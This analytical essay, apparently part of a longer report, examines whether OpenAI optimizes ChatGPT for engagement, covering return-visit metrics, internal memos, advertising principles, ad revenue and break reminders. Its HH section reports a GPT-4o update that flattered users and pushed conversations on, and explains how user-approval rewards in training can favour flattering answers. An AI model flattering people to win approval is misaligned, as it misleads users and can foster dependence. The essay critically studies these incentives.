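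A more basic limitation is that everyone in the trial was supposed to open ChatGPT every day, so it shows very little about people who come back more or less often. Its findings are about time spent, and they give OpenAI a good reason to make time spent a low priority. Random assignment does support one finding, that a company's design choices can lengthen use. Participants assigned the engaging voice spent 6.16 minutes a day, around 40% more than the 4.35 minutes spent by those assigned text.

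### Later evidence on benefit and dependence

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the best test so far of whether people can want to return to an AI without benefiting from it, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups can be attributed to the model's warmth.

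In the first session, participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People with warm models reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship. They did not find the warm models more helpful, and after a month their emotional and social health was no better. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between participants' "wanting" and their "liking".

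Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether wanting and liking the AI had risen or fallen. Both had risen for 45.2%, while 23.0% wanted the AI more but liked it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. Because the sorting put everyone into one of four groups, some people will have landed in that one through ordinary fluctuation. The comparison between the randomized groups is more reliable. It implies one additional person with this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm model instead of a cold one, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional subjects.

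The trial's conversations were scheduled, so it measured participants' wish to return rather than actual returns. Its results also depend on warmth, and most people use ChatGPT for other things. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI's own analysis found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15% of users, which would be 1.2 million people out of 800 million. That is far too few to explain why most users return. A looser definition, which counts anyone who uses AI for companionship or emotional support, gives a larger group. In a survey before their trial, Kirk and colleagues found that 33% of participants had used AI this way in the past year, and 4% did so daily.

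Studies that follow people for a year come closer to measuring the retention that Turley cares about. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who had used it more intensively at the start were much more likely to still be using it. Those who kept up intensive use also reported slightly lower well-being, mostly explained by less time with other people in person. A manager who looked only at one-year retention would have counted these users as successes. But the effects were small, the study wasn't randomized, and a companion app is a poor guide to how people use ChatGPT for practical tasks such as tax forms.

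How often people use AI is closer to what the critics object to, and Suh, Hadley and Saha measured it directly in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), which followed up 114 adults a year after an earlier experiment. Problematic use had a correlation of 0.44 with frequent use, and a stronger one, 0.69, with using AI to manage feelings or get through difficulties. The second correlation is probably somewhat inflated, because the questionnaire for problematic use itself includes turning to AI to relieve anxiety, and the researchers measured both at the same time. Suh and colleagues warn against treating frequent use as a problem when the person is still in control of it. Most of their participants were still in control, with only seven scoring above the midpoint of the scale.

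There is less evidence that frequent use helps people, and it comes mostly from apps built for mental health. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull et al., 2026) followed 1,284 new users of a chatbot called Ash for four weeks and described the results as promising. But several of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash, and the study had no control group, so it can't rule out that people who sign up at a low point would have recovered anyway. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomized trial of a well-being app, required participants to use it twice a week, and they averaged 3.49 days. The paper interpreted the extra days as a sign of the app's appeal. OpenAI makes a similar inference about ChatGPT. In both cases, the extra visits show that people liked something about the product, but what they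 liked may not be what helps them.

### Telling useful return from compulsive return

Two people who open ChatGPT every morning look the same in a retention figure, even if one is learning Spanish and the other can't stop. One way to tell them apart is to ask them later, since Kirk and colleagues found that first impressions overstated how engaging people would find a warm model after a month. The wording also matters, because Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms struggle to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is a low bar. A question about regret, such as how many of last month's visits a person would skip if they could, would probably reveal more.

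People can be wrong about what is good for them, so OpenAI would also need to look at outcomes outside the product, such as sleep, time with friends, or whether the form got filed. These effects may be small. In the social media experiments that Cunningham and colleagues reviewed, changes to ranking usually moved well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. To detect an effect of that size with the usual 80% chance of success, a researcher would need roughly

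2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 6,300 people in each group

That is more people than any of the chatbot trials above had in total, but a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

The most direct test is whether people cut back when it is easy to do so. An opt-in setting would not be enough, because the default affects what people choose. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 0.72% of people hid "like" counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. A fairer test would give a random group of users a weekly limit that they could remove with one tap. If most removed it and were still glad of their extra visits months later, that would support OpenAI's reading of return visits. If many kept it and didn't miss the extra visits, that would support the critics, although some would keep it out of inertia, so researchers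 would have to ask about that too. The strongest sign of compulsion would be people who wanted to stay within the limit and repeatedly failed.

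## Which measures decided what was released in 2025

When a company's measures conflict, it has to act against at least one of them, so its choice is better evidence of its priorities than what its executives say about them. OpenAI faced such a conflict in April 2025 over an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The fullest account is by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. Some spoke with OpenAI's approval, and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

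By then OpenAI had been collecting usage figures for two years. Turley told the reporters, on the record, that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. He said this was controversial because OpenAI had until then judged its work by how impressive the research was, and colleagues asked why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

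### The HH update

Engineers built many versions of the update, each meant to improve science, coding and vaguer traits such as intuition in a slightly different way. OpenAI chose the handful that scored highest on its intelligence and safety evaluations and A/B tested them with some users. Four employees said that people in the tests preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it each day.

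HH also went through a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model at length to catch problems that automated tests miss. The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, ran the check. One member told the Times that HH felt off because it pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI released HH anyway and finished rolling it out on Friday, 25 April.

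Users complained right away. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI confirmed much of this in its account of 2 May. It wrote that its standard evaluations had generally looked good and that users in the A/B tests seemed to like the update, but that some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off. It launched the update despite those doubts because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The claim that HH also won on daily returns comes only from the four unnamed employees. OpenAI's account includes "usage patterns" among the things it looks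 at in A/B tests, which is consistent with that claim but doesn't confirm it.

The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. According to the three employees, staff had noticed the sycophancy and opened a channel to discuss it. Both accounts could be accurate if that discussion never reached the formal review, but if the employees are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than it acknowledged.

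HH is the best-documented case of OpenAI choosing a version that people came back to despite objections about its quality. OpenAI made that choice more than three months before the August statement, so it is evidence of past practice, not of a broken promise. Users also preferred HH's responses, which might have been enough to justify the release, so it is unclear how much the daily returns mattered. Neither account gives the size of either effect or mentions how many minutes people spent using ChatGPT. A model too eager to keep talking may well have made conversations longer, but there is no report that OpenAI counted this in its favor.

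The withdrawal is also evidence that OpenAI considered more than how many users returned each day. It dropped the version within days, before it could know whether the better return figures would last. A company that cared only about those figures would have been slower to act, although public ridicule gave OpenAI another strong reason.

The version OpenAI restored, which staff called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had described on X as too sycophantic. According to the Times, OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding. OpenAI seems to have put capability ahead of tone in that decision, and usage may not have been a factor. GPT-5, which flattered people less, replaced GPT-4o as the default in August.

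### How users' approval entered the training

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. It wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

According to the May account, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT responses to the signals it already used in training. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

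A small example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose training combines two signals, and *w* is the weight on user feedback:

combined reward = (1 − *w*) × main signal + *w* × user feedback

- candid answer: main signal 0.8, user feedback 0.5
- flattering answer: main signal 0.6, user feedback 0.9

When *w* is 0.2, the candid answer scores 0.74 and the flattering answer scores 0.66. Raising *w* to 0.4 changes those scores to 0.68 and 0.72, and the flattering answer wins whenever *w* is above one third. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants a flattering chatbot or rewards long conversations.

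The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the mistake, because training had pushed the model toward answers that people approve of, and OpenAI then tested whether people approved of its answers. Daily returns measure something different and could in principle have exposed the problem, but they also rose. A short test can't show whether people would have tired of the flattery after a few months, as Facebook's users apparently did with clickbait.

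This complicates Turley's argument that OpenAI does not profit from flattery. He may be right over a year or two, but the figures OpenAI had in April made a flattering model look like a success.

### What OpenAI changed

In April, OpenAI promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In August, it said it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on measures that go beyond whether someone liked an answer in the moment. It did not publish the new weights or explain how it measures long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is also not quite the same as task success, since people can be content with a chatbot that gets little done for them.

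The May account comes closer to a rule for cases where usage and quality conflict. OpenAI committed to treating problems with a model's behavior, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do so based on indirect measurements or staff judgment, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Before April, the evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, let volunteers try some updates before launch, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

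Under this rule, Model Behavior's objection could have stopped HH's release. The rule is more useful than the August statement in one respect, because it identifies a situation in which OpenAI must block a launch despite good usage figures. But OpenAI did not say how serious a concern has to be or who decides, and it did not promise to disclose when it blocks a launch for this reason.

The rule also only blocks releases and doesn't cover the choice between versions that pass the behavior review. If one passing version completes more tasks and another brings more people back each day, OpenAI could release the second without breaking its commitment, and could do the same at every later update.

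A veto based on staff judgment depends on those staff's position in the company. In August 2025 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told employees that Model Behavior, a team of roughly 14 researchers, would join the larger Post Training group, which improves models after their initial training. OpenAI confirmed the change, according to *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*, a TechCrunch report reprinted by Ammon News. The move might give specialists in tone more say during a model's development, when problems are easier to fix. It also means they report to the head of the group whose models they assess, which could make it harder for them to object to a finished model.

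### The October memo and its 5% goal

Some users found GPT-5 cold, and on 8 August, four days after OpenAI published its statement, Altman announced the return of GPT-4o for paying users. In his post, which Willison (2025) reproduces, he wrote that OpenAI would "watch usage" in deciding how long to offer older models. This is an ordinary way to decide whether to maintain an old product, but it meant that OpenAI planned to let usage inform the future of a model it had itself found too agreeable.

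In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he called the competitive pressure the greatest the company had ever faced and said the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In the article, OpenAI responded with its general statement about "healthy engagement".

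OpenAI could reach such a goal in two ways, because

average daily users = weekly users × average days of use per week ÷ 7

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI could meet the target by reaching 840 million weekly users who came as often as before, or by having the same number of users come 5% more often, for example 4.2 days a week instead of 4. The Information reported that ChatGPT had 910 million weekly users in early 2026, and that growth of nearly 14% would have more than met the target even if no one used ChatGPT more often. OpenAI could therefore have adopted the target without meaning to make existing users more dependent.

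Staff who choose between versions of a model can't use an A/B test to see whether a version attracts new users, because the test fixes how many people see each one. A version can raise the number of daily users in the test only by bringing those people back more often. A goal for daily users therefore leads these staff to prefer versions with higher daily return rates, and HH had won on that measure. The main safeguard would be the veto that OpenAI had promised in May.

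Unlike the HH decision, the October memo came after the August statement, so it is fair to judge the memo by that statement. The memo doesn't contradict it, because OpenAI had written that it pays attention to whether people return daily, and the number of daily users can rise while visits get shorter. But a numerical goal with a deadline is a stronger commitment than paying attention. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe only one of the memo's goals, so whether OpenAI had a comparable goal for task success is unknown. If it didn't, its staff had a clearer reason to work on return visits than on task success, which OpenAI says it cares about most.

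OpenAI's next models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, were warmer and better at workplace tasks. Its leaders told investors that growth had picked up again in 2026 because of these models, The Information reported, but nobody can tell from the growth figures which change attracted people. The distinction matters because in the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found warm models more engaging but not more helpful.

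### The December memo and user signals

On 1 December 2025 Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red". He called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and for delays to other work, including AI agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), which relied partly on unnamed sources. Google's new Gemini 3 had outscored OpenAI's best model on several benchmarks.

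*How OpenAI's Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT*, by Palazzolo, Muppidi and Efrati, cites an employee who said that in earlier years usage had surged with every big upgrade to the underlying model. Over the previous year, staff had noticed that people were responding differently to such improvements. If greater intelligence no longer attracts users as it used to, a company has more reason to work on whatever else they respond to, which may be speed and reliability, or charm.

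Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) described how Altman wanted to respond in their Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. He called for "better use of user signals", according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, which draws on the Journal's reporting. He also wrote that OpenAI should top rankings like LM Arena, where people choose which of two models' answers to the same prompt they prefer.

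Tangermann takes this to mean that OpenAI would rely more on user feedback to raise engagement, even if its models became more sycophantic. Altman's phrase about signals is too vague to show whether he is right. It could refer to thumbs-up ratings like those behind HH, in which case OpenAI was returning to a method that had already failed. It could also refer to the long-term satisfaction that OpenAI had promised in April to weight heavily, or to a way of using the ratings that corrects for flattery.

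The remark about LM Arena is easier to interpret. A vote there records which answer someone liked when they read it, and does not depend on how long they use a product, whether they return, or whether the answer worked. A model can therefore rise in the ranking by giving more pleasing answers as well as by giving better ones. Aiming for the top of that ranking is consistent with what OpenAI had said about time spent, but it fits poorly with another part of the August statement, where OpenAI wrote that it wanted to measure more than whether someone liked an answer in the moment.

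In March 2026, after the code red, Turley told BG2Pod that OpenAI takes a lot of user feedback with recent updates, including GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. "We methodically address it," he said, adding that this shows up in retention. If the feedback consists of complaints about wrong or tiresome answers, acting on it is good maintenance. He did not say whether OpenAI ever declines to make a change users ask for because it would be bad for them.

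### What is known about minutes

The reporting on HH and the two memos describes no target for time spent. The company-wide goal that OpenAI missed in 2025 was also a number of users, one billion a week by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told investors on a private call that time spent had declined slightly after the company introduced content restrictions in early August, according to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI CFO acknowledges ChatGPT growth slowdown tied to content restrictions* (2025). The evidence is thin, since TBPN Digest was summarizing a report by Alex Heath, who relied on someone on the call. Friar was answering a question about outside data that showed growth stalling, and at first she disputed the data. If the report is accurate, OpenAI tracks time spent closely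 enough to link a small drop to a particular change, but that doesn't show that increasing time spent is a goal.

OpenAI planned to loosen the restrictions for adults from December, and TBPN Digest infers that the company thought they reduced engagement. The reason Altman gave in October was that they made ChatGPT less useful or enjoyable for many people. OpenAI may have had both motives. But the episode also lends some support to OpenAI's public position, because the company kept the restrictions for at least three months while people spent less time in ChatGPT and its growth slowed.

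## Whether advertising changes the promise

In August 2025 OpenAI could point to its subscriptions, which bring in the same monthly fee however long someone chats. Advertising earns money from people who pay nothing, and often earns more when they see more ads. On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT. In the same post it published five principles, one of which restates the promise about time spent.

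### The fifth principle

Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of Applications, signed the announcement, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). The ads would go to adults in the United States on the free plan and on Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month. More expensive plans would have none. In brief, the principles are:

- Mission alignment: OpenAI pursues advertising to support its mission and make AI more accessible.
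- Answer independence: ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and they always appear separately and with a label.
- Conversation privacy: OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
- Choice and control: users can turn off personalization, and OpenAI will always offer a way to avoid ads.
- Long-term value: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", and user trust and experience come before revenue.

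The sentence about time is firmer than anything in the August post. By saying "we do not optimize," OpenAI rules out giving time spent any weight, whereas in August it had only ranked time spent below task success.

It is also narrower, since Simo mentions neither finished tasks nor return visits under this principle. She comes closest under answer independence, where she writes that OpenAI optimizes answers for what is most helpful, but that line concerns single answers. A company that worked to raise its daily users, or the number of messages they send, could truthfully publish the same denial. Simo doesn't specify whether she means training, release decisions, team goals or revenue, though most readers will take an unqualified denial to cover all four.

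Simo's ranking of trust above revenue was new. OpenAI did not need to rank them in August, when it argued that helping people and earning money went together. A ranking matters only when the two conflict, so Simo was conceding that advertising might bring them into conflict.

In June 2026, CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic that works on internet policy, published *Advertising Will Change AI*, a commentary by dfewer. It objects that the principles are in the present tense and contain no commitment to keep them. That is too broad, since Simo promised that OpenAI would "always" offer a way to avoid ads and wrote that its commitment to putting users first "won't change". But the objection is right about time spent, where she described OpenAI's current practice without promising to keep it.

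### What OpenAI has repeated since

OpenAI began the test on 9 February and set out its principles again in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The English text on the company's Romanian page, *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026), keeps the heading "Long-term value" but omits the two January statements that followed it. Instead, OpenAI describes how ads can help people discover products while they compare options or work toward a decision. The post ends with a list of what "will always remain true", which includes independent answers, private conversations and meaningful control for users, but not time spent.

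The promise's absence from the closing list is weaker evidence of a retreat than it looks, because the list also leaves out OpenAI's mission, and nobody would conclude that the company had given that up. Users and journalists were asking mainly about privacy and biased answers, so OpenAI had good reason to focus on those. OpenAI also refers readers back to the principles it had "previously shared". Still, it did not include this promise among those it called permanent.

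The later posts follow the same pattern. On 31 August, in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its ads principles still guide it, and listed labels, answers kept separate from ads, privacy and control. It did not repeat the sentence about time, but because it did not revise the principles, the January wording appears to stand. OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, covers practical matters such as who sees ads and how to control them. Its *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, present the rules on where ads may appear as a way to protect trust.

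OpenAI now cites trust when it expands advertising. On 26 March, 45 days into the ad test, it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", low rates of people dismissing ads, and improving ad relevance. It cited these results as grounds for expanding to Canada, Australia and New Zealand. By 11 August it had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, and by the end of that month it reported ads in more than 40 countries.

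OpenAI did not define the trust metrics or give any figures for them. A survey question, a complaint rate and a retention figure could each be called a trust metric, and they might show different results. The test was also short, and trust may decline slowly, as Facebook's gains from clickbait did. In the August post, OpenAI wrote only that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience "have remained strong", which is a weaker claim because a measure can fall and still be strong.

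Asad Awan, one of the leaders of OpenAI's advertising work, explained the company's priorities on its own podcast on the day the test began. According to a summary, Stellar Moments' *The Thinking Behind Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the order is:

user trust > user value > advertiser value > revenue

Awan said OpenAI had arrived at this ranking through "hundreds of rounds" of debate, and gave an example. Someone clicks on a very relevant ad and buys the product, but then wonders whether the app was listening through the microphone. The user gained something of value but lost trust, so under this ranking OpenAI shouldn't show such an ad.

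If OpenAI applied the ranking literally, it could not accept even a tiny loss of trust for any amount of revenue. Hardly any company could run ads under that rule, since some people distrust all ads, so OpenAI presumably tolerates small losses. How much loss it accepts depends on metrics that only OpenAI can see. The ranking does not include time spent. If a longer conversation counts as user value because the user enjoyed it, staff could follow Awan's ranking and still make visits longer.

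### What one more answer is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how advertising changes OpenAI's incentive. Suppose people who see ads make 10 million visits a day, ChatGPT shows one ad for every five answers, and advertisers pay $20 per thousand views.

daily ad revenue = visits × answers per visit × ads per answer × price per view

- five answers per visit: 50 million answers, 10 million ads, $200,000
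- six answers per visit: 60 million answers, 12 million ads, $240,000

One more answer per visit is worth $40,000 a day, or about $14.6 million a year. It earns the same however long the user spends reading it, because advertisers pay per view. OpenAI could therefore avoid optimizing for time spent and still profit from a chatbot that ends each answer by offering to do something else, the practice Systrom complained about. More visits would raise revenue just as much, since 12 million visits of five answers each also bring in $240,000 a day. This strengthens the worry about daily use that Hitzig raised when she resigned over the ads.

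But answers also cost money to produce. In this illustration each answer earns an average of 0.4 cents, so longer visits are profitable only if an answer costs less than that. At one cent per answer, the figure in the earlier subscription example, the extra 10 million answers would cost $100,000 and bring in $40,000, so OpenAI would have a financial incentive to keep visits short. That incentive won't last if computing gets cheaper as quickly as Altman has described.

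Actual prices may be higher than $20. *How do ChatGPT ads work?*, a page on the anonymous website ChatGPT Ads Info, gives a price of about $60 per thousand views at launch, and a later drop toward $25. With one ad for every five answers, that would be 1.2 cents per answer at first and 0.5 cents later.

The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that ads per user per hour in the United States rose by 105% between April and 29 July 2026, according to *OpenAI publishes ad-credit policies*, an article by the marketing agency Relevant Audience. OpenAI hasn't published a figure. If the estimate is right, an hour of use earned OpenAI more in late July than in April, unless the price per ad roughly halved. An increase from such a low starting point is normal for a new advertising business, and it doesn't show that anyone tried to make visits longer.

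#### Payment by click or by sale

If advertisers pay for clicks, revenue depends less on the length of a visit. If one in 200 of the same 10 million ads gets a click that pays $4, the 50,000 clicks earn $200,000, as before. A sixth answer raises this to $240,000 only if people keep clicking at the same rate. If they have already found what they wanted, it may add nothing.

Charging advertisers per sale would go further in the same direction. OpenAI might earn several dollars from a two-minute visit that ends with someone buying a tent, and nothing from an evening of small talk. This fits well with the idea that people should get what they came for and leave. But it would also give OpenAI a reason to prefer conversations about things people can buy, and answers that encourage them to buy. That would strain its promise of independent answers more than its other promises.

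OpenAI uses a mixture. In the August post, it wrote that payment per click and "outcome-optimized" bidding now make up the majority of campaigns. In outcome-optimized bidding, software adjusts an advertiser's bids to produce more of some result, such as purchases, but the advertiser doesn't necessarily pay only when a purchase happens. These campaigns also may not bring in the majority of revenue. In its *Frequently asked questions* for advertisers, OpenAI describes the goal of campaigns that target conversions (sales or other desired actions) as better results and "not simply" spending the whole budget.

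To run such campaigns, OpenAI has to learn what people do after they leave ChatGPT. It offers advertisers a pixel, which is code for their websites that reports actions such as purchases, and a second tool that sends similar data directly. When people shop with an advertiser, OpenAI therefore has some of the evidence of task success that it lacks for other tasks, and it risks focusing mostly on the successes it can measure.

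### Whether the principles can hold

OpenAI relies heavily on keeping ads and answers apart. According to Stellar Moments, Awan said that the model has no information about which ad is on the screen, and that if a user asks about the ad, ChatGPT will say it doesn't know. Users can choose to send the ad to ChatGPT and ask about it. This separation should stop the model from adding praise for the company that paid for the ad.

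The technical separation would not stop OpenAI from letting ad revenue influence which model it releases. In an A/B test, a version that asked more follow-up questions might show more ads and earn more, even if the model had no information about the ads. The promise that ads do not influence answers rules out choosing a version on those grounds if it is read broadly, but not if it covers only what happens within a conversation. There is no evidence that OpenAI has chosen a model this way, but the technical separation doesn't rule it out.

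OpenAI also keeps ads out of conversations about sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics. This is probably the best safeguard for people who might be harmed by heavy use, because OpenAI earns no ad money from a long conversation about depression. Awan said that OpenAI also doesn't use conversations on these subjects to choose ads elsewhere. But the safeguard depends on software that recognizes the subject, and a lonely person's nightly chat may look like small talk. A habit that begins in conversations without ads can also lead someone to have more conversations that show ads.

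People can pay to avoid ads, but not on Go, the cheapest paid plan, which costs $8 a month. Free users can refuse ads if they accept fewer messages each day, so OpenAI in effect offers them a larger allowance in exchange for seeing ads. This is a reasonable way to cover costs, and Awan argued that the alternative is to cut free users off after a handful of questions. But it also means that people who accept ads can use ChatGPT for longer than those who refuse them.

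Simo, who had helped build Facebook's advertising business, made a different argument in an interview, Heath (2026), *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT*. She said ads in ChatGPT would look more like Google's, which respond to what someone is trying to find. Her comparison supports the promise about time, because a search engine can earn well from a short visit, whereas a social media feed earns more the longer people scroll. But the Bing bug showed that search ads can also earn more when the results get worse.

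The writer Manton Reece (2026) responded on the day the principles came out that once a company makes money from ads, "it's hard not to optimize for more ads". The CIPPIC commentary rewrites each principle as a cynic might read it. In the cynic's version of the fifth, OpenAI optimizes for retention, then conversion, then revenue per user, and protects the user's experience only enough to prevent an exodus.

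The first step of that sequence is already happening, since Turley has said that OpenAI looks at retention. The second has begun, at least for advertisers' campaigns. The third would be the real change, because a company can raise revenue per user without helping users more. The commentary bases its argument on incentives and the history of other platforms, and gives no evidence that OpenAI has yet made ChatGPT worse for the sake of ads. It also barely discusses how subscriptions and business customers might restrain OpenAI, which depends on how much of its revenue comes from ads.

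### How much the ads earn

Advertising is so far a small share of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI announced on 31 August that ads had reached an annualized run rate of $1 billion, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Friar, the chief financial officer, said in early December that the rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday spike on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion figure may reflect only a few days of heavy shopping.

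Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that OpenAI's total annualized revenue was $50 billion in October. It was about the same at the end of November, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI's annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*. Ads therefore make up about 4% of revenue at their pre-holiday rate, or 6% at their peak.

OpenAI's claim that it has too much trust to lose is easy to believe while ads bring in roughly $2 billion a year and the rest of its business brings in $48 billion. When the podcast's host pressed Awan on whether the separation between ads and answers would erode, Awan replied that all of OpenAI's products depend on trust and that it has other sources of income. Ads would reduce OpenAI's total revenue if they drove away more than about 4% of that other income. But most of the other income comes from customers who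 see no ads, so OpenAI could annoy its free users a good deal before the damage reached its larger subscriptions and business contracts.

Simo told Heath that ads would remain a minority of revenue for "probably forever". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April, citing a source familiar with presentations to investors, that OpenAI expected $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, $11 billion in 2027 and $100 billion by 2030. For $100 billion to be a minority, total revenue would have to exceed $200 billion, more than four times the current rate.

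OpenAI is almost certainly behind on the first of those targets. Even if ads had earned at a rate of $1 billion a year from launch until the end of August, $2 billion until Cyber Monday and $3 billion for the rest of the year, they would bring in only about $1.3 billion in 2026. Total revenue was almost flat through October and November, so the company has a strong reason to earn more from ads.

The 2030 projection assumes 2.75 billion weekly users, or about $36 of ad revenue per user per year. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, so at the pre-holiday rate each brings in less than $2 a year. User growth would less than triple revenue, and OpenAI would also need to earn roughly 18 times as much per user. Higher prices and ads that lead to more sales could provide part of that increase. OpenAI could also show more ads per answer, get people to ask more questions, or bring them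 back more often. Simo's sentence about time spent doesn't directly rule out any of these.

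## What the break reminders do and what they show

On the day OpenAI published its August 2025 statement, it began showing a pop-up in long ChatGPT sessions. The message opens with "Just checking in", followed by a reminder that the user has been chatting a while and a question about whether this is a good time for a break. The pop-up has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful".

OpenAI did not say how long a session must last to trigger the reminders. It said only that it would "keep tuning when and how they show up" so that they feel natural and helpful. Among its later posts, *Helping people when they need it most* refers to "very long sessions", while *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* mentions "long sessions" and adds that all users have the feature. OpenAI does not appear to have since published the threshold, the share of users who see the reminders,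 or what those users do next. It is also unclear whether the pop-up still appears in its original form in 2026.

### One tap and no limit

Users have to click or tap through the message to keep using ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT will now remind you to take breaks, following mental health concerns*, which compared it to Nintendo's reminders. OpenAI did not announce any limit on use after the reminder. A writer at Vice who had found it easy to lose track of time with chatbots called it "a nice touch", but noted that users can dismiss it. Zac Hall, a senior editor at 9to5Mac, doubted that such prompts work "without seeing actual data", and thought the changes gave OpenAI some protection from criticism. Hall's request for data was reasonable, and OpenAI still doesn't seem to have met it.

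There is a good case for keeping the reminder light. Someone who has spent two hours fixing a program may be getting what they came for, and a lockout would get in the way. A brief interruption may be enough for a person who has lost track of time, but it will probably do much less for someone who knows how late it is and can't stop.

The buttons are a little odd, because neither says "Take a break". "Keep chatting" answers the question with a no, and "This was helpful" is presumably the yes. The second button could give OpenAI something it lacks, which is a sign of task success from a person who is about to leave. But it would be a poor measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people see the message:

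- 700 tap "Keep chatting"
- 200 tap "This was helpful"
- 100 close ChatGPT without tapping either

The helpful taps are 20% of everyone who saw the message, or 22% of those who tapped a button, but neither figure is a success rate. Some of the 700 may have finished one task and started another. Someone who wants to stop after a frustrating hour has no button for that. The word "this" on the helpful button could equally refer to the reminder or the conversation. OpenAI has not said whether it uses the taps to measure anything.

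The reminder also depends on the length of a single session, not the total for the day. Someone who opens ChatGPT thirty times a day for five minutes each time uses it for two and a half hours and may never see the reminder. YouTube's reminder has the same weakness because, according to Google's *Take a break reminder*, its timer resets when someone closes the app or pauses a video for more than 30 minutes. But YouTube lets users turn the reminder on and choose how often it appears. People who turn it on have already decided they want to be interrupted, so even a large drop in their viewing would not show how well an unrequested reminder works on everyone else.

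### What studies of similar prompts suggest

*Can't Stop* (2026), a paper on short-video apps, sorts device-level tools for reducing phone use by how much they intrude. Usage timers show people how long they have spent, and persuasive prompts encourage them to pay attention to what they are doing. Break reminders interrupt them and may suggest another activity, such as a breathing exercise. Blockers restrict access or make it harder. The paper treats "timeboxing", in which people set their own time limit for a session, as a separate alternative. ChatGPT's pop-up is a break reminder, but it appears inside the app and doesn't suggest a breathing exercise.

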